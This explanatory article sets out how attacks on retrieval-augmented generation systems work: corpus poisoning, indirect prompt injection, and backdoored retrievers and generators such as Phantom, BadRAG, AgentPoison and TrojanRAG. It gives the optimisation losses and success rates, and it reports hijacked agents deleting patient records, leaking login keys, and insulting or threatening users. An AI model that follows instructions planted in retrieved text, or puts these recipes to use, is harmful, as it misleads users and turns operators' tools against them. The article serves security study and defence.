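# How retrieval poisoning differs from backdoors and indirect prompt injection

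## How a retrieval system answers, and where it can be altered

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the input a language model uses to write its answer. Search engines and customer-service chatbots work this way because training fixes a model's knowledge at a certain date, while the operator can update a collection of documents at any time. However, an attacker who gets a page into the collection can change the answers other people receive without altering the model. Security researchers call such attacks corpus poisoning, backdoors or indirect prompt injection, and they use the terms so loosely that the same attack can have different names in different papers. Telling the attacks apart requires knowing how the system works and which part of it the attacker changed.

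### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the system that gave the method its name. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million chunks of 100 words, which together form the corpus. An encoder, a model that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding), processed every chunk, and the vectors went into an index. When a question comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector, and a search finds the k chunks whose vectors are closest to it, where k is a small number such as 5 or 10. The encoders and the search together form the retriever. The generator, a language model, then receives the question joined to these chunks and writes the answer.

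The system measures how close a question and a passage are by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A larger sum means a closer match. Many later systems use cosine similarity, which does the same after removing the effect of the vectors' length. The encoders are trained to produce vectors that give a large sum when the passage answers the question. The calculation includes no check of whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

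Later systems follow the same order with some changes. Lewis and colleagues ran the generator on each chunk separately and combined the resulting probabilities. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes a layout in which all k passages go into a single prompt with the user's question and the operator's standing instructions. The retriever in this layout is a separately trained model, and operators can download several good ones for free. Many systems also have a reranker, a slower model that reorders the retriever's candidates and passes only the best to the generator.

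### What an attacker can change

Write G for the generator, R for the retriever and K for the corpus. The system's answer to a query q is then

S(q) = G(q, R(q, K))

where R(q, K) stands for the k passages that the retriever picks out of the corpus. G and R are trained models, so their behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers they learned in training. K is only text. An attacker can alter any one of the three and leave the others intact. Planting a set of documents P turns K into K ∪ P, and the answer becomes G(q, R(q, K ∪ P)). Tampering with the retriever's training puts some R′ in the place of R, and tampering with the generator's training puts G′ in the place of G. The query itself comes from the user, who in these attacks is usually the victim and has done nothing wrong.

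These changes require very different levels of access. To alter G or R, an attacker must interfere with its training or get the victim to install a tampered model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, point out that this is hard when the operator takes its models from a company such as Meta or Google. But outsiders can often change the corpus. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a knowledge base that takes in product reviews and support tickets, where an attacker can submit one. For corpora drawn from Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of the documents.

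Changes to K and changes to the model's weights are also repaired differently. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the index with a newer one updates the system's knowledge without retraining. Similarly, deleting a planted page undoes the change to K, but no change to the documents will repair altered weights.

### Four names and where they came from

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. The idea goes back to attacks on statistical spam filters. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) recounts how attackers influenced the training data so that the filter would block legitimate mail. Some authors also use the term for tampering with a corpus that the system reads at run time.

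A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Gu and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2017, considering a customer who pays someone else to train a model. A dishonest trainer must deliver a model that reaches the accuracy the customer asked for on the customer's own test data, but whose output differs from that of an honestly trained model on any input containing the trigger. One of their networks recognised American road signs but mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a small mark such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than 1%. The hidden behaviour was stored in the network's weights, but it is disputed whether behaviour must be stored there to count as a backdoor.

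Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents in a corpus so that answers based on them serve the attacker. Zhong, Huang and colleagues introduced the term in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023). They computed short passages that a retriever would return for many unrelated questions, and distinguished their attack from data poisoning because it doesn't change the retriever.

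In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into content that a model reads while serving someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), arguing that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. It does so because the generator receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text. The content can come from a corpus, but it can also be an incoming email or a web page that the user has asked a browser assistant to summarise.

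"Data poisoning" and "corpus poisoning" refer to what the attacker altered, "backdoor" refers to when the effect appears, and "indirect prompt injection" refers to what the text does once a model reads it. One attack can therefore fit several of these terms. Standards bodies also have their own definitions.

### One shop, five attacks

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support assistant whose corpus holds manuals, policy pages and customer reviews. Five attackers target it.

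| Case | What the attacker alters | What activates the effect | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corpus: one added page | Any question about the warranty | The page gives a false warranty period, and the assistant repeats it |
| B | Corpus: one added page | A question that names a certain brand | The retriever returns the page, which it does for no other question |
| C | Corpus: one added page | Any question for which the retriever returns the page | The page tells the assistant to recommend a certain site |
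| D | Weights of a retriever that the shop downloaded, plus one added page | A certain phrase in the question | The retriever returns the added page |
| E | Weights of the generator | A certain phrase in the question | The generator misbehaves, with no document involved |

Researchers have built all five in some form. Case A is the attack of Zou and colleagues, who planted texts supporting a wrong answer to a chosen question. Case B follows Chaudhari and colleagues, whose single document reaches the generator only when the query contains a chosen word or name. They call this backdoor poisoning, although it doesn't change any model's training. Case C is the attack Greshake and colleagues described, delivered through the corpus.

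*Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) is an example of case D. It describes a retriever that works normally on clean queries but returns the attacker's passages on triggered ones. The attacker has to alter both the retriever and the corpus, since the retriever can only find passages that are in the corpus. Case E applies the backdoor of Gu and colleagues to language models. For example, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever a certain phrase comes first.

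### How researchers count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted queries on which the system does what the attacker chose. In case B, the targeted queries are only the questions that name the brand. If one customer question in fifty names it and the attack works on 60% of those, the assistant goes wrong on 1.2% of all questions. A tester who tries 100 random questions then has about a 30% chance of never seeing the attack succeed.

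Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary queries, without the trigger, that the system answers correctly. A backdoor needs high attack success and must leave clean accuracy intact, or the owner will notice. Khilar's models come close to this, with attack success near 1.00 and clean accuracy of about 0.88. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Llama2-7B, an open language model, on instruction data in which a fifth of the examples carried a trigger. When the trigger was a fixed sentence and the goal was rude replies, training raised attack success from 1.4% to 96.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 57.8% to 50.9%. When the trigger was a style of writing and the goal was refusal to answer, attack success reached 87.0%, but clean accuracy was only 16.5%. The model presumably treated ordinary questions as triggered ones, and an owner would notice accuracy that low.

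The same two measurements apply to the other cases. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of case D, tampering with the retriever changed an answer-quality score on clean questions by at most 1.92 points in either direction, while inserting the trigger lowered it by 18.8 to 30.9 points. For planted documents, the counterpart of clean accuracy is how the system handles unrelated questions. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested one planted document against 100 unrelated queries. The retriever never returned the document, and the system's usefulness changed by one point.

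Attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable, because the papers define success differently. Zhong and colleagues counted a success whenever a planted passage appeared among the top results, regardless of the answer. Zou and colleagues checked whether the reply contained the attacker's answer as a string, which agreed fairly well with human reading (with GPT-4 as the generator, for example, the rates were 97% by string matching and 92% by human reading). Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a much wider gap when they planted one passage for each of 100 questions, with no defence in place. The attacker's answer appeared as a string in 60 replies, but a judge model classified only 35 as endorsing it and 9 more as uncertain. String matching counts a reply as a success even if it mentions the false answer only to reject it. Zou and colleagues planted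 five texts per question, enough to fill the generator's whole context, which probably made their generators less likely to hedge.

### Two chances, multiplied

A planted document has to get past the retriever and then has to work on the generator. So, for attacks through the corpus,

P(success) = P(the generator receives the document) × P(chosen answer, given that it does)

Suppose customers of the shop ask 100 questions about the warranty. The retriever returns the false page of case A for 80 of them, and the generator repeats the false period in 60 of those 80. The attack success rate is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. (The equation is exact only if the system would not have given the attacker's answer anyway, which is why Dahal and Xiong also run every question against the clean corpus.)

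A planted document may be retrieved but fail to produce the attacker's answer, or it may be able to produce that answer but not be retrieved. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a corpus of 2.7 million and compared several designs. When the planted text was just the question itself, the retriever returned every copy, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. The passages of Zhong and colleagues, which are jumbles of tokens optimised for retrieval, were retrieved 99% of the time, and 1% of the attacks succeeded. When the planted text was only a false statement, the retriever returned 48% of the copies, but the attack still succeeded on 69% of questions, since one text out of five can be enough. Placing the question in front of the false statement raised retrieval to 96% and attack success to 97%. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, the false statement alone was retrieved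 99% of the time and the attack succeeded on every question, so retrieval depends a good deal on the questions and on what else is in the corpus.

With a reranker, there are three factors. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured them. In their setting, which is close to case C, an attacker adds text to a product page so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product. The retriever passed ten pages to the reranker, the reranker passed five to the generator, and the generator recommended three products. The table gives results for 200 queries with a vector-based retriever. The two middle columns are calculated by dividing the published rates.

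| Text added to the product page | Retriever returns the page | Reranker passes it on, if returned | Generator recommends it, if passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to abandon the task | 68.0% | 37.5% | 68.6% | 17.5% |
| Persuasive text that a language model refined by trial and error | 98.5% | 73.6% | 81.4% | 59.0% |
| Token string optimised against the generator | 79.5% | 8.2% | 15.4% | 1.0% |

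Earlier studies skipped the first step by putting the altered page among the candidates by hand. Tested that way, the fixed instruction scored 46.0%, more than two and a half times its rate with the first step included. One small model, Qwen3-8B, served as both reranker and generator here, so the individual percentages may not apply to stronger systems. The 15.4% is also based on only 13 pages.

These product pages were already likely to be retrieved because most of their text was about the product the customer wanted. Without such text, the first factor can be zero. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted instructions in 11 standard document collections and found that retrievers never returned them for natural queries. When they put a short optimised string, as few as ten tokens long, in front of the instructions, the retrieval rate rose to nearly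 100%. They call this string a trigger fragment, but it is in the document, not the user's query. In one test, a single email prepared this way led GPT-4o, working in a team of software agents, to send out secret login keys in more than 80% of trials.

The second factor varies with the generator. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran the same 15 attack scenarios against five language models. The lowest success rate was 46.7% (7 scenarios) with GPT-5.3, and the highest was 93.3% (14 scenarios) with Llama 4. That difference is large, but 15 scenarios are too few to rank the models in between. The second factor also varies with the other passages retrieved alongside the document. When Dahal and Xiong planted five passages per question instead of one, the number of replies containing the attacker's answer rose from 60 to 96 out of 100. Part of that rise may come from the first factor, because five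 passages have five chances of being retrieved.

In case D, the attacker raises the first factor, retrieval, by training the retriever in advance to return the page when the question contains the phrase. The attack still depends on the generator for the second factor. Case E has no retrieval factor, so once the phrase is in the question, success depends only on the altered generator.

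## How a trigger can be built into documents or into the retriever

In case B, the retriever returns the planted page only when the customer names a certain brand. The page is plain text, so it can't check the question itself. Whether it is returned depends on how the retriever turns questions and passages into vectors. An attacker can therefore create a trigger by writing a page that an existing retriever will match to certain questions, or by training the retriever to return the page for those questions. Phantom, BadRAG and AgentPoison, three attacks from 2024, leave the retriever unchanged, while TrojanRAG, from the same year, retrains it. The published success rates for these attacks are out of date, since newer models have replaced the ones they attacked, and a 2025 benchmark got very different results for some of them.

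### One question, with and without the brand

Suppose the shop's retriever returns the three closest passages (k = 3) and the brand is Norvik. One customer asks "How do I reset my headphones?" and another asks "How do I reset my Norvik headphones?" The similarity scores in the table are invented.

| Passage | Score without the brand | Score with the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Reset guide | 0.82 | 0.80 |
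| Pairing guide | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Battery care | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Norvik product page | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Planted page that repeats "Norvik" | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Planted page optimised for the retriever | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The retriever returns the reset guide, the pairing guide and the battery page for the first customer's question. For the second, it returns the reset guide, the optimised page and the Norvik product page. Naming the brand shifts the question's vector, so every score changes, but the optimised page's score rises far more than the others.

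To get into the results, a planted page has to score higher than the third-best genuine passage. That requires a score above 0.69 when the customer doesn't name the brand, Norvik, and above 0.71 when they do. The optimised page scores high enough only when the customer names Norvik. The page that repeats the brand name also scores higher when the customer uses the name, but at 0.64 it still ranks below four genuine passages.

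### The three parts of a Phantom passage

Chaudhari and colleagues built Phantom to find such a page automatically. They assumed a system that searches the files on someone's own computer, where a single spam email or download can add a document. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the corpus, but in the basic version does need copies of the victim's retriever and generator to calculate how changes to the text would affect them. This requirement is plausible because many operators use models that anyone can download.

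The planted passage has three parts, joined end to end:

p = s_ret ⊕ s_gen ⊕ s_cmd

The first part, s_ret, is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the retriever return the passage. The middle part, s_gen, is another string of tokens that makes the generator more likely to carry out the command in the last part, s_cmd. The command is in ordinary English, for example to refuse to answer or to say something negative about the brand. Chaudhari and colleagues kept the whole passage shorter than one chunk because otherwise the retriever might return one part without the others.

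To find s_ret, they start with n queries that don't contain the trigger and make a second copy of each with the trigger t added at the end. They then look for the string that minimises

L_ret = (1/n) Σ [ sim(p\*, qᵢ) − sim(p\*, qᵢ ⊕ t) ]

Here sim is the retriever's similarity score, and p\* is the passage without its middle part, which doesn't exist yet. p\* already includes the command because the command's words also affect the passage's vector. The loss falls when the passage moves away from the plain queries or closer to the triggered ones. In the table above, the optimised page contributes 0.31 − 0.78 = −0.47. If a question about deliveries contributes 0.28 − 0.71 = −0.43, the average of the two is −0.45.

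This formula doesn't depend on the other passages in the corpus. A page that scored 0.10 without the brand and 0.57 with it would also contribute −0.47, but the retriever wouldn't return it, because 0.57 is below the 0.71 needed for retrieval. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee retrieval, and Chaudhari and colleagues separately measured how often the retriever missed the passage.

The search uses an older method called HotFlip. It starts with a row of placeholder tokens and goes through the positions in order. At each one, it uses the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes as the token's vector changes) to choose the replacement that should lower the loss most. The result can be unreadable because the loss doesn't measure readability.

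Next comes s_gen. Let xⱼ be the generator's complete input for a triggered query, including the planted passage and the other retrieved passages, and let o be the words with which the attacker wants the answer to begin. The search minimises

L_gen = −Σⱼ log Pr(o | xⱼ)

which is the same as making that opening as probable as possible across many triggered queries. A well-known earlier method, GCG, replaces one token at a time. Chaudhari and colleagues replace several at once and halve the number after each round, which needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate. The position of the string mattered a good deal. With the generator Vicuna-7B, attacks succeeded on 81% to 89% of queries when s_gen came before the command, but only 40% to 48% when it came after.

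### Why repeating the name wasn't enough

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether an attacker could skip the optimisation and fill s_ret with copies of the trigger. They tried "xbox", "lebron james" and "netflix", and the passage never appeared among the top five results in any run. They argue that a well-trained retriever responds to the meaning of the whole query, and a list of names has little to do with what someone is asking about. Competition from other passages probably contributed too, because their corpus, MS MARCO, holds more than 8 million passages from the web, many of which must be about the Xbox or Netflix.

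Even an optimised string must be long enough to work reliably. For the trigger "xbox", the retriever failed to return the planted passage 82.3% of the time when s_ret was 32 tokens long, 56% at 64 tokens, 4% at 128 and 0% at 256.

Some words can't serve as triggers at all. Write f(q) for the vector of a query q, and s(q) for the score of the lowest-ranked passage that the retriever still returns. A trigger can work only if there is some vector v such that

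f(q)·v > s(q) for every query with the trigger, and
f(q)·v < s(q) for every query without it.

If s(q) were the same for all queries, this would mean that a flat boundary separates the triggered queries from the rest. If the trigger word hardly changes the query's vector, the two groups stay mixed and no document can separate them. Even when a suitable v exists, the attacker still has to find text whose vector is close enough to it. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words from real search queries and counted a word as usable if its attack succeeded more than once. About half were usable, and the distance between the average triggered query and the average plain query predicted fairly well which ones.

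The optimised string is also specific to the retriever. Most of the tests used a retriever called Contriever. When Chaudhari and colleagues tried passages optimised for it on a further-trained version of Contriever, the passages reached the top five only 16% of the time, and they never did so on two unrelated retrievers, DPR and ANCE. The choice of corpus made little difference, as a passage prepared with MS MARCO also reached the top five every time in a corpus drawn from Wikipedia. An attacker therefore needs to know the victim's retriever much better than the victim's documents.

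### What Phantom achieved in 2024

In the main tests, the retriever passed five passages to the language model. Each success rate is averaged over three runs of 25 queries that naturally contained the trigger. The triggers were "iphone", "netflix" and "spotify" for refusals, and "amazon", "lebron james" and "xbox" for negative opinions. The table gives the range of success rates across each set of three triggers.

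| Generator | Refusals without attack | Refusals with attack | Negative opinions with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 50.7–52.0% | 86.7–93.3% | 80.0–90.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.3–33.3% | 88.0–100% | 81.3–89.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 49.3–57.3% | 66.7–85.3% | 82.7–84.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 6.7–18.6% | 74.6–93.3% | 85.3–96.0% |

The refusal rates overstate the attack's effect, because these generators often answered that they didn't know even without a planted document. For "spotify" with Gemma-7B, the attack raised refusals only from 57.3% to 66.7%. The negative opinions are better evidence, since none of the generators produced any without the attack. But the answers counted as successes differed greatly. Gemma-2B and Vicuna-7B tended to follow the hostile opening with invented criticism, while Llama3-8B tended to follow it with a proper answer to the question, which a customer would find odd but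 might still find useful.

The retriever missed the planted passage in at most 10.7% of these queries. The generator was the larger obstacle, and how large depended on the attacker's goal. The command alone made all four generators refuse to answer, and it also made Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B produce the negative opinions. For "lebron james" with Vicuna-7B, however, the command alone worked on only 17.3% of queries, and adding s_gen raised this to 81.3%. The command alone never produced abusive answers. After a much longer search for s_gen, Vicuna-7B insulted the user in 52% of trials and Llama3-8B threatened the user in 28%. When the system could send email, Llama3-8B misused that ability in 54.7% of trials with the command alone and 64.0% with s_gen.

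Chaudhari and colleagues couldn't optimise s_gen for closed models, whose weights are secret, so for those models they planted only the retrieval string and the command. They got refusals on 50.7% to 68.0% of queries with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.7% to 25.3% with GPT-4. They don't report how often these two models refuse without the attack, so the attack may not have caused all of these refusals.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried Phantom on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions about files on the user's computer. They didn't know which retriever it used, so they optimised the passage for Contriever. A document with the trigger "xbox" still came first in the results, and the generator followed its command. In another test, the corpus was about 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron and the trigger was "credit". When a question contained that word, the system printed the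 retrieved emails in full, but a question about finance without it didn't bring up the planted document. The attack's success is surprising because the passages transferred badly between retrievers in the controlled tests. However, they show only a few example conversations and give no success rate, so it's hard to say how reliable the attack was.

In all these tests, an ordinary user types the trigger while asking about a well-known company or person. The attacker doesn't have to contact that user or change the question.

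### BadRAG: the same kind of trigger, a different loss

BadRAG, by Xue, Zheng and colleagues, also uses a trigger that the attacker fixes in advance. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe it as similar to Phantom apart from its loss, which is contrastive. In its usual form, a contrastive loss for a planted passage p, a triggered query q⁺ and a set of plain queries q⁻ is

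L = −log [ e^(sim(p, q⁺)/τ) / ( e^(sim(p, q⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(p, q⁻)/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between high and low scores. Phantom's loss gives every plain query equal weight. A contrastive loss concentrates on the plain queries that are still too close to the passage. With τ = 0.1, for example, a plain query that scores 0.60 has about 18 times as much influence on the next change to the passage as one that scores 0.31. This should help against the mistakes that matter most to the attacker, namely ordinary questions that bring up the planted page and might expose it.

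BadRAG also causes refusals differently from Phantom, whose command orders the generator to refuse. BadRAG's text is designed to activate the generator's safety training, so that the model declines to answer as it would decline a dangerous request. The trigger is again something an innocent user may type.

### AgentPoison: searching for the trigger itself

Phantom and BadRAG depend on how much the chosen word changes a query's vector, and many words change it too little. In AgentPoison, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) instead searched for a trigger that moves queries to a part of the vector space where ordinary queries don't fall.

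They attacked agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. The agents were built for driving, answering questions and handling patient records. Each agent keeps a memory of past queries paired with their solutions. When a new query comes in, the agent retrieves the pairs whose queries are most similar and shows them to the language model as worked examples. The attacker adds a few pairs to this memory. In each, the query is an ordinary one with the trigger inserted, and the solution contains the action the attacker wants, such as a sudden stop or the deletion of a patient's data. Because the planted pairs work as examples, they needn't contain a command.

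The search for the trigger minimises

L_uni + λ L_cpt, subject to L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh

The uniqueness loss, L_uni, falls as triggered queries get further from the clusters that ordinary queries form. The compactness loss, L_cpt, falls as triggered queries get closer to one another, and λ sets its weight. L_tar falls as the language model becomes more likely to choose the attacker's action. L_coh measures how improbable the triggered query is according to a small language model, so limiting it keeps the trigger from looking like gibberish. The two η values are the highest values of L_tar and L_coh that the attacker will accept. The search replaces one token of the trigger at a time and keeps several candidate triggers as it goes.

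If it succeeds, every triggered query lands in the same small region, with the planted pairs as its nearest neighbours, and ordinary queries land far away. The attacker therefore needs few pairs. The planted pairs made up less than 0.1% of the memory, which would be fewer than ten in a memory of 10,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues report high success even with a single planted pair and a one-token trigger.

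On average, the agent retrieved planted pairs for 82% of triggered queries, and the attack succeeded end to end on 63%. The second of the previous section's two factors would therefore be about 0.63 / 0.82 = 0.77. The paper's abstract gives average attack success as above 80%, which fits the retrieval rate better than the end-to-end rate. Performance on queries without the trigger fell by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues assumed access to the weights of the agent's encoder when searching for triggers, but they report that the triggers also worked on other encoders, including a closed one from OpenAI.

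Unlike Phantom's trigger, AgentPoison's is an optimised string that people are unlikely to type by chance, even if it reads fairly naturally. The attacker must either use the agent personally or get the string into someone else's query, for instance by hiding it in a template that people copy. If only the attacker can activate the planted pairs, the attack is still dangerous in a shared agent that can delete records, but it is much less useful for misleading the public about a brand.

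### TrojanRAG and other altered retrievers

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, put the trigger into the retriever's weights, as in case D. They argue that the language model is a poor place for it because companies often offer their models only through an online interface, which gives an attacker no access to the weights, and because further training can remove a backdoor that took a lot of work to install. An attacker does have the resources to train a retriever, and can then publish it for others to download. The attack leaves the language model unchanged and requires no knowledge of its weights or design.

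The attacker begins by choosing triggers and target answers. A separate language model then writes texts that support each target answer and relate closely to the question. It also extracts the subject and object of each query, which give the retriever additional examples to learn from. The attacker adds the texts to the corpus and trains the retriever on ordinary and triggered queries together:

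R(θ) = R_c(θ) + Σᵢ R_pⁱ(θ)

Here θ stands for the retriever's weights. R_c is the loss on ordinary queries, which the retriever should match with the right passages, and R_pⁱ is the loss on queries with the i-th trigger, which it should match with the attacker's texts. Both are contrastive losses. Without R_c, the retriever would probably perform badly on ordinary questions, and people would stop using it. Cheng and colleagues separate the backdoors by question type so that they don't interfere with one another. For example, all triggered questions that begin with "who" can lead to the same name.

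Backdooring the retriever is mathematically similar to attacking the corpus, because both try to make triggered queries similar to planted text. Phantom and BadRAG optimise the words of the passage, AgentPoison optimises the words of the trigger, and TrojanRAG trains the retriever. An attacker who controls the retriever doesn't need a trigger word that already affects the query's vector, because training can make the retriever sensitive to almost any word. The planted text can also be ordinary prose, with no optimised string.

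Some of TrojanRAG's triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", which the attacker types. Others were common phrases such as "Can you tell me?", which any user might type without knowing what they do. Cheng and colleagues measured how often each of four language models gave the attacker's answer to questions from Natural Questions (a set of real Google searches), using the stricter of their two measures. With a clean system, three of the models scored 1.5% to 5%, and the fourth, ChatGLM, scored 57% for reasons that are unclear. With TrojanRAG, the scores were 76.5% to 90% for the triggers the attacker types and 83.5% to 89% for the common phrases. On the harder questions of HotpotQA, Vicuna gave the attacker's answer 75% of the time with the triggers the attacker types and 61% with the common phrases.

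Like the attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*, TrojanRAG works only if the corpus contains the planted texts. The attacker must therefore compromise both the retriever and the corpus, unless they publish a retriever with a ready-made corpus and the victim installs both.

Zhang and colleagues left attacks that alter the retriever out of their benchmark. They consider such attacks often unrealistic, especially when operators use closed retrievers or ones from trusted publishers. That seems right for an operator who pays a large company to compute its vectors, but it's less convincing for one who downloads a specialised retriever from an unknown publisher because it scores well on medical or legal text.

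### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, published in May 2025, compared 13 attacks on the corpus under the same conditions. In the standard setting, Contriever was the retriever and GPT-4o-mini was the generator. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers. The goal of Phantom, BadRAG and AgentPoison was to make the system refuse whenever the question contained the trigger. For each of five standard question sets, Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 questions that the clean system had not refused.

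They ran the main tests with cosine similarity and repeated some with the dot product, which doesn't correct for the length of the vectors. They also added to each corpus five or thirty texts per question that supported the right answer. The table gives the range of attack success across the question sets in each test.

| Attack | Cosine, original corpora | Dot product, original corpora | Cosine, five correct texts added per question |
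|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 0–35% | 72–81% | 0–1% |
| AgentPoison | 99–100% | 99% | 0–5% |

(The dot-product column covers three question sets for Phantom and BadRAG and one for AgentPoison. For AgentPoison on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the main results give 0% and the defence tests give 100% in the same setting without a defence. The retriever returned the planted texts every time, so 0% looks like a slip, and the table uses 100%.)

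Phantom failed completely with cosine similarity but worked on almost every question with the dot product. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the vectors, which an attacker can exploit when the retriever uses the dot product. Suppose the invented scores for the shop are dot products, and every vector has length 1 except that of the optimised page, which has length 2. Cosine similarity divides by the length, so the page's score for the question about Norvik headphones falls from 0.78 to 0.39. The page then drops out of the top three and no longer affects the answer. Chaudhari and colleagues used dot products in their analysis of triggers, so this failure doesn't contradict their 2024 results. An attacker who knew that the victim used cosine similarity could optimise for it, but making the vector longer would no longer help.

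AgentPoison did well under both measures, presumably because its trigger sends queries in an unusual direction and the planted text contains the same trigger. In this version, the planted text combined the trigger with an instruction to refuse, so the result is better evidence about AgentPoison's retrieval method than about its demonstrations.

The benchmark tested Phantom under easier conditions than Chaudhari and colleagues did, because it used five planted texts instead of one. Zhang and colleagues measured retrieval with an F1 score, which combines the share of the five results that are planted with the share of the planted texts that appear among the results. With the dot product, Phantom scored a perfect 1.00 on HotpotQA, which is possible only if there are exactly five planted texts and they fill all five places. Chaudhari and colleagues planted a single document, so the generator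 also received four genuine ones that could influence its answer.

None of the three attacks did better than 5% on the enlarged corpora. In the original corpus for Natural Questions, the retriever typically found only one text that supported the right answer, which left room for planted texts. The added texts filled that room, but they make the test unusually hard because Zhang and colleagues began each one with the target question. Few real corpora contain five passages that begin with a customer's exact words, though a good page of frequently asked questions may come close. With the dot product, all three attacks also stayed at or below 4% on the enlarged versions of Natural Questions.

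Refusal is also hard to measure here. Zhang and colleagues noticed that adding a trigger to a question often made even a clean system answer "I don't know", so they had to screen the questions, which they did with Contriever. When they changed the retriever to ANCE, Phantom had an apparent success rate of 35%, but ANCE had retrieved none of the planted texts, so the attack can't have caused those refusals. In conversations of several turns, the planted texts were again never retrieved, yet the apparent success rate ranged from 20% with GPT-4o-mini to 73% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

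Zhang and colleagues also excluded PR-Attack because its attacker has to put a trigger into the user's query. AgentPoison's optimised trigger has to be in the query too. Its 99% to 100% rate therefore applies only to people who already type that string, and there may be very few of them. Phantom's and BadRAG's rates apply to everyone who mentions the brand.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPoison on a question-answering agent with a memory of 10,000 pairs. Its success rate ranged from 4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% with GPT-4o. The average over seven language models was about 39%, well below the 63% that Chen and colleagues had reported. The attacker stored the trigger's vector directly in the memory, so the planted pair should have been easy to retrieve. Most of the variation probably comes from how each model responded to the instruction once it was in the input. An adapted version of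 BadRAG did better than AgentPoison on six of the seven models, with 91% on GPT-4o and 35% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

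## Whether a triggered document is a backdoor

Chaudhari and colleagues call the attack in case B backdoor poisoning, and Chen and colleagues call AgentPoison a backdoor attack, but neither attack changes any model's weights. The shop in case B has no backdoor if the word requires a change to a model, because every model it runs is exactly as its maker trained it. If the word also covers triggered behavior that comes from elsewhere in the system, the shop has had a backdoor since the page about Norvik headphones entered its corpus. The definition matters in practice because an engineer who hears "backdoor" and replaces the generator will leave the planted page in the corpus.

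### Two definitions

On the training-based definition, a backdoor is behaviour that a model has learned and stores in its weights. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this definition, in which the attacker modifies the model so that it behaves as expected on regular inputs and gives a preset output on inputs that carry the trigger. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) classifies backdoors as attacks that enter through the training data during the learning phase and persist in the model's parameters. Prompt injection instead enters through the text a model receives, takes place while the model is in use, and ends with the session.

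A planted page doesn't fit either of their categories well. Like a prompt injection, it reaches the generator at run time and changes no parameters, but it stays in the corpus after the session ends and affects every later customer who names the brand.

On the behavioural definition, a system has a backdoor if it acts normally without the trigger and as the attacker chose with it. Chen and colleagues state this as two quantities that the attacker tries to make as large as possible. Write S_P for the system with the planted documents P in its corpus, t for the trigger and a for the attacker's chosen output. The two quantities are

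Pr[ S_P(q ⊕ t) = a ] and Pr[ S_P(q) = b(q) ]

where q is a random query of the kind the system ordinarily receives, q ⊕ t is the same query with the trigger inserted, and b(q) is the proper response to q. The first is the attack success rate and the second is clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues use the second to distinguish their attack from ordinary poisoning, which makes a system worse across the board. Weights don't appear in either expression.

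### Applying them to the shop

In case B, S_P(q) is G(q, R(q, K ∪ P)), and the generator and retriever are unchanged. Suppose the assistant refuses to answer 90 of 100 questions that name Norvik but answers 100 other questions as well as it did before. The system as a whole then meets the behavioural definition of a backdoor.

The generator doesn't meet the training-based definition. The attack changes its inputs but not its weights, so it responds to any given input as it did before. If the shop deletes the page, a customer who names Norvik gets a proper answer again, even though the trigger is still in the question. In case E, by contrast, the phrase alone would make the generator misbehave, even with an empty corpus.

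The planted page does add one vector to the index. However, the encoder calculated that vector from the page's text without any training, and the vector disappears when the shop removes the page.

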